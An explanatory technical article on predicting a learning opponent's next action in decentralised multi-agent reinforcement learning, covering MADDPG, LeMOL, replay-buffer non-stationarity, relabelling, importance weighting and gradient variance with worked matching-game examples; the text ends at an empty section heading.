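# Predicting a learning opponent's next action in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning

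## Learning against an opponent whose policy cannot be inspected

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward for an action usually depends on what the other agents do at the same moment, so predicting their next actions helps an agent estimate the value of its own actions and decide which to favour. In many training set-ups, one program runs all the agents and can look up what any of them would do. An agent that trains on its own has to predict the others' actions from their observed behaviour. Any such other agent is usually called an "opponent", whether it is a rival or a partner.

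### Markov games and Q-learning

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the two-player version, the game is in some state $s$ at each step. Agent 1 and its opponent, agent 2, choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time. The transition function $P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and each player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a_1,a_2)$. A player may not see the whole state. What it does see is its observation $o_i$, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. (A policy with memory takes the whole history of observations instead.)

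Each player tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma=0.95$, a reward ten steps away has about 60% of the weight of an immediate one.

Leave the opponent out for a moment. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning estimates it for the best possible policy, using the fact that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The deep Q-network (DQN), which represents $Q$ with a neural network, does this by minimising

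$$\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a').$$

The number $y$ is the target, and $\bar Q$ is the target network, an older copy of the Q-network that changes only slowly. Without it, every training step would also change $y$. The algorithm trains on random batches of past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ drawn from a store called a replay buffer. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for keeping one: each transition can be used in many updates, and random batches reduce the correlation between consecutive transitions.

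Actor-critic methods train two networks. The critic is a Q-function trained towards targets like the one above, and the actor is a policy trained to choose actions with higher Q-values. These methods suit continuous actions such as steering angles, for which the maximum in the DQN target is hard to compute.

All of this assumes that an action taken in a given state leads to the same distribution of outcomes now as it did when the agent stored the transition.

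### Why stored experience misleads

The simplest way to handle an opponent is to treat it as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, each agent does this by running ordinary Q-learning on its own actions. The problem is that the value of an action can change as the opponent learns. Consider a game with one state in which both players choose left or right, and agent 1 earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. If the opponent goes left with probability $q$, agent 1's expected reward is $q$ for left and $1-q$ for right. Early in training $q=0.9$, so left is the better choice. Then the opponent learns, and $q$ falls to 0.2. The expected reward is now 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right, although neither the rules of the game nor agent 1's behaviour has changed.

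If agent 1 learns from a replay buffer in which 80% of the stored plays of each action date from the earlier period, it estimates the value of left as $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$ and the value of right as 0.24. It therefore keeps choosing left and matches the opponent only 20% of the time.

Murphy writes the general form of the problem as the transition function that agent 1 experiences if it attends only to its own action:

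$$P_1(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s).$$

The rules of the game stay fixed, but the opponent's policy changes whenever the opponent learns, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues identified the other agents' policies as the non-stationary part of a single agent's value equation in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They argued that an independent learner without a replay buffer can cope as long as it gradually tracks those policies, but that a buffer keeps training it on obsolete experience. Earlier teams had shortened the buffer or switched it off, which wastes data.

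One of their fixes weights each stored transition by the current probability of the opponent's recorded action divided by its probability when the transition was stored. In the matching game, an old play in which the opponent went left gets weight $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$, and one in which it went right gets $0.8/0.1=8$. The weighted averages are then the correct 0.2 and 0.8. But the calculation needs the opponent's action probabilities at both times, so it doesn't help an agent that cannot inspect the opponent's policy.

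Non-stationarity hurts learning to varying degrees in practice. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that independent Q-learning may fail to converge when the other agents are also learning, but can also perform well.

### Making the opponent's action an input

The remedy is to record the opponent's action and make it an input to the Q-function, which turns it into a joint-action critic, $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$. In the one-round matching game this critic is a table with four entries: 1 for the two matching pairs and 0 for the other two. Those entries are right for every $q$, so old and new plays no longer contradict each other. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, put the general point as an equation. For any two pairs of policies $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $(\pi_1',\pi_2')$,

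$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2,\pi_1,\pi_2)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2,\pi_1',\pi_2').$$

Once the actions are known, the policies that produced them carry no further information about the next state.

A joint-action critic removes the opponent's policy from the transition probabilities, but its target still depends on that policy. Suppose the players play the matching game twice, with a discount factor of 0.9, and agent 1 intends to go left both times. If both go left in the first round, the value of that round is $1+0.9q$, where $q$ is the probability that the opponent goes left in the second. This is 1.81 when $q=0.9$ and 1.18 when $q=0.2$. The game fixes the reward of 1, so a stored transition that records it remains correct. The $0.9q$ term depends on what the opponent will do next, and its current policy may differ from the one it followed when the buffer was filled.

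### MADDPG and its call to the opponent's network

Lowe and colleagues built their algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), on this idea. Every agent has its own actor and its own critic. The actor is a deterministic policy $\mu_i$ that maps the agent's own observation to an action. The critic takes the actions of all agents and some state information $x$, in the simplest case everyone's observations, $x=(o_1,o_2)$. Write a prime for the next time step and a bar for a target network. Agent 1's critic then minimises

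$$\mathcal L(\theta_1)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q_1(x,a_1,a_2)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

$$y=r_1+\gamma\,\bar Q_1(x',a_1',a_2'),\qquad a_1'=\bar\mu_1(o_1'),\quad a_2'=\bar\mu_2(o_2').$$

The reward $r_1$ and the next observations $x'$ come from the replay buffer, and agent 1 computes $a_1'$ with the target copy of its own policy. But to compute the last term, $a_2'=\bar\mu_2(o_2')$, agent 1 has to run the opponent's target policy network on the opponent's next observation. Because the target copy lags only slightly behind the opponent's current policy, $a_2'$ reflects the opponent's recent behaviour even when the stored transition is old.

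The actor, with parameters $\phi_1$, follows the policy gradient

$$\nabla_{\phi_1}J=\mathbb E_{x,a_2\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\nabla_{\phi_1}\mu_1(o_1)\,\nabla_{a_1}Q_1(x,a_1,a_2)\big|_{a_1=\mu_1(o_1)}\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer. The algorithm draws a stored situation, puts in the action that agent 1 would take there now, and asks how the critic's value would change if that action shifted slightly. It then adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the value. Nothing here calls the opponent's network, because $a_2$ comes from the buffer. That leaves a weakness, since the stored $a_2$ is the choice of an older policy. In the matching game, 76% of the buffer's opponent actions are "left", so even a perfect joint-action critic would push the actor to the left.

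Lowe and colleagues acknowledged that updating the critic requires the other agents' policies, but considered this "not a particularly restrictive assumption" for agents trained in simulation. They also described a version that learns approximations of those policies from observation. Their experiments used a buffer of one million transitions, a discount factor of 0.95, and target networks that moved 1% of the way towards the current networks at each update. In one task, a "speaker" agent knows which coloured landmark is the goal and has to direct a "listener" to it. Listeners trained with MADDPG reached the goal 84.0% of the time, against 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent algorithm it extends, and 24.8% for DQN. MADDPG's critic receives both the other agent's observations and its actions, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

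Later work has made the case for centralised critics look weaker. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that policies limited to local information receive the same expected gradient from a centralised critic as from decentralised ones. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that centralised critics give policy updates a higher variance, and that decentralised critics were regularly more robust in its experiments. However, the 2024 proof concerns critics that have converged on the value of the agents' current policies. It does not cover a critic learning from a buffer of an opponent's past behaviour, where ignoring the opponent's action causes the damage described above. According to Amato, MADDPG has largely gone out of use because newer methods often perform better. It is still a convenient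 starting point for this problem because the opponent's policy is a separate term in its target that can be replaced.

### What decentralised training takes away

MADDPG uses centralised training for decentralised execution, in which each agent acts on its own observations but training may use every agent's. Amato describes this as the most common arrangement in the field. It requires a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, in which somebody has access to all the agents. Agents that learn while already interacting, with no prior coordination, have no such phase. Rivals also have reasons to keep their networks private. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which presents a method for shaping an opponent's learning, notes that in adversarial settings an agent typically has to infer the opponent's parameters from its behaviour.

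| Information about the opponent | Use in MADDPG | In decentralised training |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy network | Supplies $a_2'$ in agent 1's target | Unavailable |
| Observations | Input to agent 1's critic and to the opponent's policy network | Unavailable |
| Rewards | Train the opponent's own critic | Unavailable |
| Executed actions | Input to agent 1's critic | Usually assumed visible |

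*Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) works through this change for MADDPG. Its decentralised critic, $Q_1(o_1,a_1,a_2)$, takes agent 1's own observation and both agents' actions. Predicting agent 2's actions cannot fully make up for the loss of $o_2$, because the stationarity equation above conditions on the true state. If agent 1 sees only part of the state, different states can produce the same observation, and how often each does so depends on the agents' policies. Foerster and colleagues found in their own derivation that partial observation adds terms to the value equation that depend indirectly on the other agents' policies, and they knew of no tractable way to compute them.

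Davies and colleagues explicitly make the assumption in the last row of the table, that agent 1 observes the opponent's actions as the opponent executes them. This assumption is important because the observed actions fill the $a_2$ slot in the critic and provide the examples from which agent 1 can learn to predict. Amato uses "decentralised training" in a stricter sense, in which agents do not observe each other's actions, while for Murphy, whether an observation includes them depends on the environment. Prediction is harder when actions are hidden because, as *NashDreamer* (2026) argues, a learner then cannot distinguish the workings of the environment from the opponent's strategy.

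Being able to run an opponent's network is also weaker access than being able to understand it. MADDPG only needs to put an observation in and get an action out. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that feeding one network's weights into another as a description of its behaviour takes too much computation and is ill-defined, since many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. A decentralised agent has neither kind of access and must work from the history of play. Lin and colleagues see two difficulties with this. The opponent's policy changes as it learns, so the history does not come from a single policy. The opponent may also be modelling agent 1, so a full account of what it will do includes its guess about what agent 1 will do.

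Agent 1's target now has a gap where the call to the opponent's network used to be:

$$y=r_1+\gamma\,\bar Q_1(o_1',a_1',\,?\,).$$

The first question is how to predict the opponent's next action from its past actions when its policy keeps changing. The second is how accurate the prediction has to be, and the matching game suggests that no single threshold applies. Suppose the opponent goes left with probability 0.2. If agent 1's model gives 0.45, an error of 0.25, agent 1 still correctly chooses right and loses no reward, though it values that choice at 0.55 instead of 0.8. If the model gives 0.55, an error of 0.35, agent 1 switches to left and its expected reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2. In a longer game, even the smaller error matters more than it does here, because the wrong value enters the targets for earlier steps.

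## How a predicted action enters the critic's target and the policy gradient

An actor-critic update can use the opponent's action in four places. Agent 1 uses the opponent's action to compute the value it is about to correct, such as $Q_1(o_1,a_1,a_2)$, and the opponent's next action to compute the target. It also evaluates the critic at an opponent action to compute the policy gradient. Some methods also give the policy a prediction of the opponent's action as an extra input. In the first three places, agent 1 can use either a recorded action or the output of its opponent model, and published methods differ in which they use.

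### MADDPG with a learned copy of the opponent's policy

Lowe and colleagues kept MADDPG's critic and replaced the call to the opponent's network with a call to an approximation, $\hat\mu_2(o_2)$, which agent 1 learns from the opponent's past observations and actions. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Agent 1 takes the opponent's latest observations and actions from the replay buffer and improves $\hat\mu_2$ by a single gradient step.
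2. It draws a batch of transitions $(x,a_1,a_2,r_1,x')$, where $x=(o_1,o_2)$.
3. For each transition, it computes its own next action, $a_1'=\bar\mu_1(o_1')$, and a prediction of the opponent's, $\hat a_2'=\hat{\bar\mu}_2(o_2')$. The bar again marks a slowly changing target copy.
4. It computes the target, $\hat y=r_1+\gamma\,\bar Q_1(x',a_1',\hat a_2')$.
5. It moves $Q_1(x,a_1,a_2)$ towards $\hat y$, using the actions in the buffer.
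6. It updates its actor with the usual MADDPG policy gradient, again taking $a_2$ from the buffer.
7. It moves the target copies a small step towards the current networks.

The target that Lowe and colleagues printed evaluates the policies at the current observations, $o_1$ and $o_2$. This looks like a misprint, because the target contains the value of the next situation, $x'$, and so needs the actions that the agents would take there. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Cooperative Policy Network* (2018) restates MADDPG's target with the next observations.

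The learned policy affects only the target, so the actor still trains on the opponent's outdated actions from the buffer. Agent 1 also still needs the opponent's observations for both the critic and the learned policy, so a decentralised agent couldn't run this method.

### LeMOL without the opponent's observations

The decentralised version of LeMOL (short for "learning to model opponent learning"), the method of Davies and colleagues, uses the critic $Q_1(o_1,a_1,a_2)$ introduced earlier. The opponent model is $\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid u,h)$, where $u$ summarises what agent 1 has observed so far in the episode and $h$ summarises the opponent's behaviour over earlier episodes. The policy, $\pi_1(a_1\mid o_1,\hat a_2)$, takes the predicted action as an input, so agent 1 runs the opponent model whenever it acts as well as when it trains. One training step has these parts:

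1. Agent 1 draws a transition $(o_1,a_1,a_2,r_1,o_1')$ from the buffer, with the summaries $u$ and $u'$ for the two time steps.
2. It finds the opponent's most probable next action, $\hat a_2'=\arg\max_{a_2}\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid u',h)$.
3. It draws its own next action from its target policy, given that prediction: $\tilde a_1'\sim\bar\pi_1(\cdot\mid o_1',\hat a_2')$.
4. It computes the target, $y=r_1+\gamma\,\bar Q_1(o_1',\tilde a_1',\hat a_2')$.
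5. It adjusts the critic to reduce $\big(Q_1(o_1,a_1,a_2)-y\big)^2$, using the actions in the buffer.
6. It returns to the earlier of the two time steps and predicts what the opponent would do there now: $\hat a_2=\arg\max_{a_2}\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid u,h)$.
7. It adjusts its policy to reduce the loss $-\mathbb E\big[Q_1(o_1,a_1,\hat a_2)\big]$, where $a_1\sim\pi_1(\cdot\mid o_1,\hat a_2)$.

The policy gradient for the last part is

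$$\nabla_{\phi_1}J=\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_{\phi_1}a_1\,\nabla_{a_1}Q_1(o_1,a_1,\hat a_2)\Big].$$

This formula requires agent 1's action to vary smoothly with the policy's parameters. If the actions are discrete, the method needs a smooth substitute for sampling, such as the Gumbel-Softmax estimator that Lowe and colleagues used for discrete messages.

The equations above correct two apparent misprints. In part 3, Davies and colleagues printed the current observation where the target policy needs the next one. Their description of the centralised version confirms that the target policies act on the next observations. In the policy gradient, they printed agent 1's action where the policy's observation should be. The paper is also ambiguous about $h$. The formula for the policy loss lists $h$ among the items drawn from the buffer, so the model would predict the opponent as it was when agent 1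 stored the transition. But they write that the model receives the latest $h$, and only that reading fits their stated aim of re-evaluating old play for the current opponent.

In the two-round matching game, suppose the buffer holds a first round in which both players went left, and the opponent now goes left with probability 0.2 in either round. The model predicts right for the second round, the target policy also chooses right, and the target is $1+0.9\times1=1.9$. Agent 1 moves the critic's value for both players going left in the first round towards 1.9. It then predicts right for the first round too, and shifts its policy towards right even though the recorded action was left. This is the correct direction, but the target is too high. The opponent goes right only 80% of the time, so the second round is worth 0.8 on average and the target should be $1+0.9\times0.8=1.72$.

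| Where the opponent's action appears | MADDPG with a learned policy | Decentralised LeMOL |
|---|---|---|
| Critic value that agent 1 corrects | Action in the buffer | Action in the buffer |
| Target | Prediction from $o_2'$ | Most probable action given $u'$ and $h$ |
| Policy's input | None | Most probable action given $u$ and $h$ |
| Policy gradient | Action in the buffer | Most probable action given $u$ and $h$ |

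Davies and colleagues also built two intermediate versions. One is a decentralised MADDPG that has an opponent model but does not pass the model's prediction to the policy. The other is a centralised LeMOL in which only the policy receives the prediction, because the critic's target can use the opponent's real network.

### Relabelling stored experience

Relabelling means replacing part of a stored transition with what the agents would do now. LeMOL relabels the opponent's action in the policy gradient, and its target likewise uses the action the opponent would choose now. In the critic value that agent 1 is correcting, LeMOL keeps the opponent's stored action, because the stored reward and next observation resulted from it. For example, if both players went left and agent 1 received a reward of 1, changing the opponent's action to right but keeping the reward would teach the critic that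 left against right gives 1, when it actually gives 0. This conflict doesn't arise when agent 1 uses the critic to compute its target or policy gradient, because it can query the critic for any opponent action.

Sometimes it is safe to rewrite an action's consequences too. Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, studied agents that send each other messages. A message carries no reward penalty and does not change the physical state, and the simulator delivers it in a known way. They could therefore run the sender's current policy on its stored observation to get a new message, then update both the stored message and what the receiver observed next. On the speaker and listener task with five landmarks instead of three, standard MADDPG scored about as well as agents that reliably reach only four of the five, while agents trained with the correction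 reached all five more often. But the correction uses the sender's policy and observations, so it requires centralised training. Ahilan and Dayan also note that the effects of ordinary actions are generally much harder to predict than those of messages.

Relabelling actions does not update the situations in the buffer. If the opponent used to defend the left side of a field and now defends the right, most stored situations still show play against a defence on the left. The opponent's new action may also be rare in the buffer, in which case the policy gradient relies on critic estimates that are mostly guesswork, even if the prediction is accurate. LeMOL has an additional difficulty because it combines $u$ from an old episode with the latest $h$. The opponent that $h$ describes might never have played the episode that way, in which case the model has to predict from a combination unlike anything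 in its training data.

### Weighting old data instead

Instead of relabelling, agent 1 can use the importance weights of Foerster and colleagues, described earlier. For a batch of transitions numbered $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta_1)=\sum_k\frac{\pi_2^{\text{now}}(a_2^k\mid s^k)}{\pi_2^{\text{then}}(a_2^k\mid s^k)}\Big(y^k-Q_1(s^k,a_1^k)\Big)^2.$$

The critic here takes agent 1's own action as an input, but not the opponent's. This is enough because the weights make the data resemble play against the current opponent.

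The weights become very uneven when the opponent starts to favour an action that it used to avoid. In the matching game, old plays in which the opponent went right make up 8% of the buffer, but each has a weight of 8, so they carry 64% of the total weight. The estimate then depends heavily on a few transitions. Foerster and colleagues limited this by clipping the weights to between 0.01 and 2. Clipping biases the estimate. In the matching game, it would change the estimated values of left and right from the correct 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.38 and 0.62.

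In their experiments, agents controlled small teams of soldiers in the video game StarCraft. Weighting improved only slightly on ordinary replay, and only for networks without memory. As the agents explored less, most weights became tiny and few transitions contributed much to learning. A simpler method, which Foerster and colleagues call a fingerprint, did considerably better. It adds the training iteration and exploration rate to the critic's input, so the critic can learn different values for different stages of the other agents' training. Ahilan and Dayan tried adding the iteration number to MADDPG's critic in their five-landmark task and found no improvement. One possible reason is that MADDPG's critic already receives the other agent's action, so the fingerprint adds less information.

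A decentralised agent could estimate both probabilities in the weight with an opponent model, but small errors in the denominator would change the weight a lot. If the opponent used to go right with probability 0.1 and the model estimates 0.05, the weight doubles from 8 to 16. Relabelling avoids this problem because it needs only a prediction of the opponent's current behaviour.

*Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (Walden, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "importance sampling" for a simpler technique, in which transitions are drawn from the buffer with a probability that falls geometrically with age. With the setting plotted in the paper, half of the draws come from roughly the latest 69,000 of 750,000 transitions. The probabilities depend only on age, so they do not adjust for how much the opponent has changed. In the paper's predator-prey experiment, the predators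 earned more reward than predators trained with standard MADDPG, but the comparison used one training run per method.

Walden and colleagues also give the actor an estimate of the other agents' actions, which resembles LeMOL's extra policy input. However, the estimate is of the actions the others have just taken, which a pre-trained network infers from two consecutive observations. The actor gets no forecast of their next actions.

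### Most probable action, sample, probabilities or expectation

LeMOL's target in the two-round game was too high because the calculation treated the opponent's most probable action as certain. To see how large this error can be, suppose that the opponent will play L with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4 at the next step, and that agent 1's model gives exactly these probabilities. Given agent 1's own next action, the value of the next step is $+1$ if the opponent plays L and $-1$ if it plays R. With a discount factor of 0.95, the next step should contribute

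$$0.95\times\big(0.6\times1+0.4\times(-1)\big)=0.19$$

to the target. The most probable action is L, which contributes 0.95 instead. That is an error of 0.76 from a perfectly calibrated model.

With two possible opponent actions, the size of this error is $\gamma(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the probability of the likelier action and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two next-step values. The error is small if the opponent almost always takes the same action, and at $p=0.99$ it would be 0.019. It is largest when the two actions are almost equally likely, where a tiny change in the model's output can also flip the contribution from $+0.95$ to $-0.95$. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the error, because agent 1 repeats it every time it computes a target for this situation.

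| How agent 1 uses the prediction | Contribution to the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action | 0.95 | Biased if the opponent's other actions have different values |
| Sampled action | 0.95 with probability 0.6, −0.95 with probability 0.4 | Noisy |
| Probabilities as input to the critic | 0.19 if the critic interpolates linearly | The critic may not have learned to handle probabilities |
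| Explicit expectation | 0.19 | One critic evaluation for every possible opponent action |

Sampling the opponent's action from the model gives the right contribution on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93. A critic trained on squared error learns the average of its targets, so this noise slows learning but does not bias it. Averaging over 16 samples would reduce the standard deviation to 0.23.

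Sampling can still overestimate the policy's value if the policy also receives the prediction. Consider one round of the matching game against an opponent that goes left with probability 0.6, and suppose that agent 1's policy is to copy the action it draws from the model. If agent 1 evaluates the critic at that same action, the two players appear to match every time. In real play, agent 1's draw and the opponent's choice are independent, so they match only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. Agent 1 would do better by always going left, which matches 60% of the time.

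*Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this in its policy update. Its agents train on transitions that they simulate with learned models of the environment and the opponents. The policy receives a sampled prediction of the opponent's action, but agent 1 evaluates the critic at the opponent action recorded in the simulated transition, which was sampled separately.

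**Probabilities as input.** Lowe and colleagues entered the logarithms of the action probabilities directly into the critic instead of sampling an action. This may not work if agent 1 has trained the critic only on actions that the opponent actually took. Suppose the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ stand for L and R. A neural network that gives the right values for those two inputs can give almost any value for $(0.6,0.4)$.

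Probabilities are more useful as an input to the policy. A policy that receives them can respond differently to an opponent that plays L 60% of the time and one that plays L 95% of the time, whereas LeMOL's policy receives "L" in both cases.

**Explicit expectation.** Agent 1 can also evaluate the critic once for each possible opponent action and weight the results by the predicted probabilities:

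$$y=r_1+\gamma\sum_{a_2'}\hat\pi_2(a_2'\mid u',h)\,\bar Q_1(o_1',a_1',a_2').$$

Here agent 1 has to choose $a_1'$ without knowing which $a_2'$ will occur, as in real play. The same weighted sum can replace the single critic value in the policy loss. With one opponent that has five possible actions, this takes five critic evaluations. With three such opponents it takes 125, which makes sampling more attractive. If actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which agent 1 usually has to approximate by sampling.

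Predicting only the most probable action can be inadequate even when the opponent's policy is deterministic, because the opponent may act on information that agent 1 lacks, which makes its behaviour uncertain to agent 1. In the game that Davies and colleagues used, agent 1 has to keep an attacker away from a goal. The attacker knows which of two landmarks is the goal, but agent 1 does not. At the start of an episode, a good model should therefore spread its probability over moves towards both landmarks.

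### Whether predictions reduce the variance of the policy gradient

Davies and colleagues also argue that conditioning the policy on the predicted action reduces the variance of the policy gradient estimate. Each batch of data yields a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the higher its variance, the more often the policy moves in the wrong direction. Their reasoning is that when the policy receives the predicted action, each update is specific to one combination of observation and opponent action, which makes the updates more stable. They attribute their agents' better performance to this reduction in variance, but they report only prediction accuracy and agent performance and do not measure the variance directly.

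Lowe and colleagues made a similar argument for giving the critic the other agents' actions. In their example, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and earn a reward only if all choose 1. A single sample then gives a gradient in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which is 25% for two agents and about 0.1% for ten. Lowe and colleagues reasoned that much of the noise in the gradient comes from the other agents' actions and largely disappears once the critic takes those actions as inputs.

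*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is true of training the critic but not of training the policy. Its example is a game in which two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. A joint-action critic is easy to train because each combination always gives the same reward. But suppose agent 1 is learning whether to choose cereal more often, and its partner picks milk half the time. A critic that takes only agent 1's own action gives cereal a value of 1.5 in every update. The joint-action critic gives it 3 or 0, depending on what the partner did in that sample, so the updates have the same average but are noisier. The paper proves that, once the critics are accurate, the variance of the policy gradient with a joint-action critic is at least as high as with a critic of the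 agent's own history and action.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, put an upper limit on the difference. For agent $i$, the extra variance is at most

$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2,$$

where $B_i$ is the maximum size of the gradient of agent $i$'s log-probabilities, and $\epsilon_j$ is the most by which agent $j$'s action can raise or lower the value relative to its average action. The limit grows linearly with the number of other agents. Averaging the critic over the other agents' actions removes the extra variance entirely, because the average is exactly the value that a critic of the agent's own action would give.

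Both proofs apply to stochastic policies and a different form of policy gradient from MADDPG's, which Kuba and colleagues explicitly exclude. But the basic point also holds for MADDPG's gradient, because averaging a gradient over a random opponent action cannot increase its variance.

LeMOL evaluates the critic at a single predicted action, which is fixed for any given $u$ and $h$. The opponent's randomness therefore adds no variance to the policy gradient. The argument of Davies and colleagues is correct in that sense, but the gradient can still be biased.

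Suppose agent 1 can choose a safe action worth 0 or a risky action worth $+1$ if the opponent plays L and $-2$ if it plays R. The opponent again plays L with probability 0.6. The risky action is worth $0.6-0.8=-0.2$ on average, so agent 1 should play safe. Its policy starts at 50–50 and has one parameter, which is the log-odds of choosing the risky action. The gradient is then a quarter of the difference in value between the risky and the safe action.

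| Opponent action in the policy gradient | Gradient towards risk | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | +0.25 or −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Most probable | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Explicit expectation | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Using the most probable action removes the noise that the opponent's action adds to the gradient, but the gradient then points in the wrong direction. Agent 1 will learn to take the risk every time and will lose 0.2 per round on average. Even if its critic has learned the value of $-2$ perfectly, the policy update never uses that value because R is never the most probable action. The explicit expectation also removes the noise from the opponent's action, and its gradient points in the right direction.

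Feeding a prediction to the policy can still help by adding information that the current observation lacks. Suppose the opponent alternates between left and right in the matching game, and agent 1's current observation does not include the previous move. A policy based only on that observation can match the opponent just half the time. If the opponent model infers the alternation from the history, a policy that receives its prediction can match every time.

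The law of total variance makes the size of this benefit precise. Let $Q$ be the critic's value at the action that the opponent really takes. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid o_1,a_1)=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid o_1,a_1,\hat a_2)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Q\mid o_1,a_1,\hat a_2]\big).$$

The second term on the right is the variance that the prediction explains, and conditioning the policy on the prediction removes it. When the opponent alternates, the prediction explains all of the variance. If the opponent instead flips a fair coin at every step, the second term is zero and conditioning removes nothing. Opponents in competitive games often have good reason to randomise, since a predictable player is easy to exploit. Against such an opponent, agent 1 could give its policy all the predicted probabilities and average the critic over them, which would preserve the model's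 information without treating a guess as a certainty. None of the LeMOL variants that Davies and colleagues tested does this.

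## Opponent models fitted to the opponent's past play

The calculations so far took the opponent's action probabilities as given, but in practice agent 1 has to estimate them from the actions it has seen. The simplest estimators assume that the opponent's policy is fixed, or that it changes slowly enough for recent play to predict the next action well.

### Counting actions

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that its opponent draws every action from one fixed distribution. It estimates that distribution from the frequencies so far:

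$$\hat\pi_2(a_2)=\frac{N(a_2)}{\sum_b N(b)},$$

where $N(a_2)$ is the number of times the opponent has played $a_2$. The player then picks the action with the highest expected payoff against $\hat\pi_2$. If the opponent in the matching game has gone left in 30 of 40 rounds, the estimate is 0.75 and agent 1 goes left.

Fictitious play requires each player to know its own payoffs in advance. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier dropped this requirement in 1998 with joint-action learners, which learn a Q-value for each pair of actions and weight these values by the observed frequencies:

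$$V(a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\hat\pi_2(a_2)\,Q_1(a_1,a_2).$$

This is the explicit expectation from the previous section, with counts as the opponent model. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that both methods require an opponent whose strategy stays the same.

Simple frequencies also ignore the moves that came just before, so if the opponent alternates between left and right, the prediction stays at 50–50. Counting what the opponent does after each sequence of recent moves solves this problem, and the technique is still in use. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes game-playing programs, one of which counts the moves that followed each sequence of the opponent's last $n$ moves, for several values of $n$. Long sequences need a lot of data. With three possible moves and $n=4$, there are 81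 sequences, so 1,000 rounds provide only about 12 observations of each on average.

### Behaviour cloning

A neural network can share data between similar situations. Behaviour cloning trains one to predict the opponent's recorded actions. Lowe and colleagues fit their approximation of the opponent's policy by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\mathbb E_{o_2,a_2}\Big[\log\hat\mu_2(a_2\mid o_2)+\lambda H(\hat\mu_2)\Big],$$

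where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the action that the opponent took. The second discourages overconfidence. If the opponent goes left 90% of the time and $\lambda=0.1$, the best prediction under this loss is about 0.88.

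Without the entropy term, the best prediction for any observation is the frequency of each action in the training data. Behaviour cloning on the whole replay buffer therefore has the same weakness as fictitious play. In the matching game, where 76% of the stored opponent actions are "left", the clone would predict left with probability 0.76 even though the opponent now goes left only 20% of the time.

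Lowe and colleagues avoid this by updating the model only on the latest samples, as described earlier. To see how quickly such a model forgets, suppose that it has one parameter, the log-odds of left, and predicts left with probability $p$. After an observed action $x$ (1 for left, 0 for right), a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the prediction by approximately

$$\eta\,p(1-p)(x-p).$$

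This amounts to a running average in which the newest action has weight $\eta p(1-p)$ and older actions gradually lose weight. With $\eta=0.125$, the newest action's weight is 0.02 at $p=0.8$ but about 0.0025 at $p=0.98$. A very confident model therefore adjusts slowly when the opponent changes.

A decentralised agent cannot see the opponent's observation. Its model has to predict from the agent's own observations and the actions it has seen, so the model also has to infer what the opponent might know.

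### How far back to look

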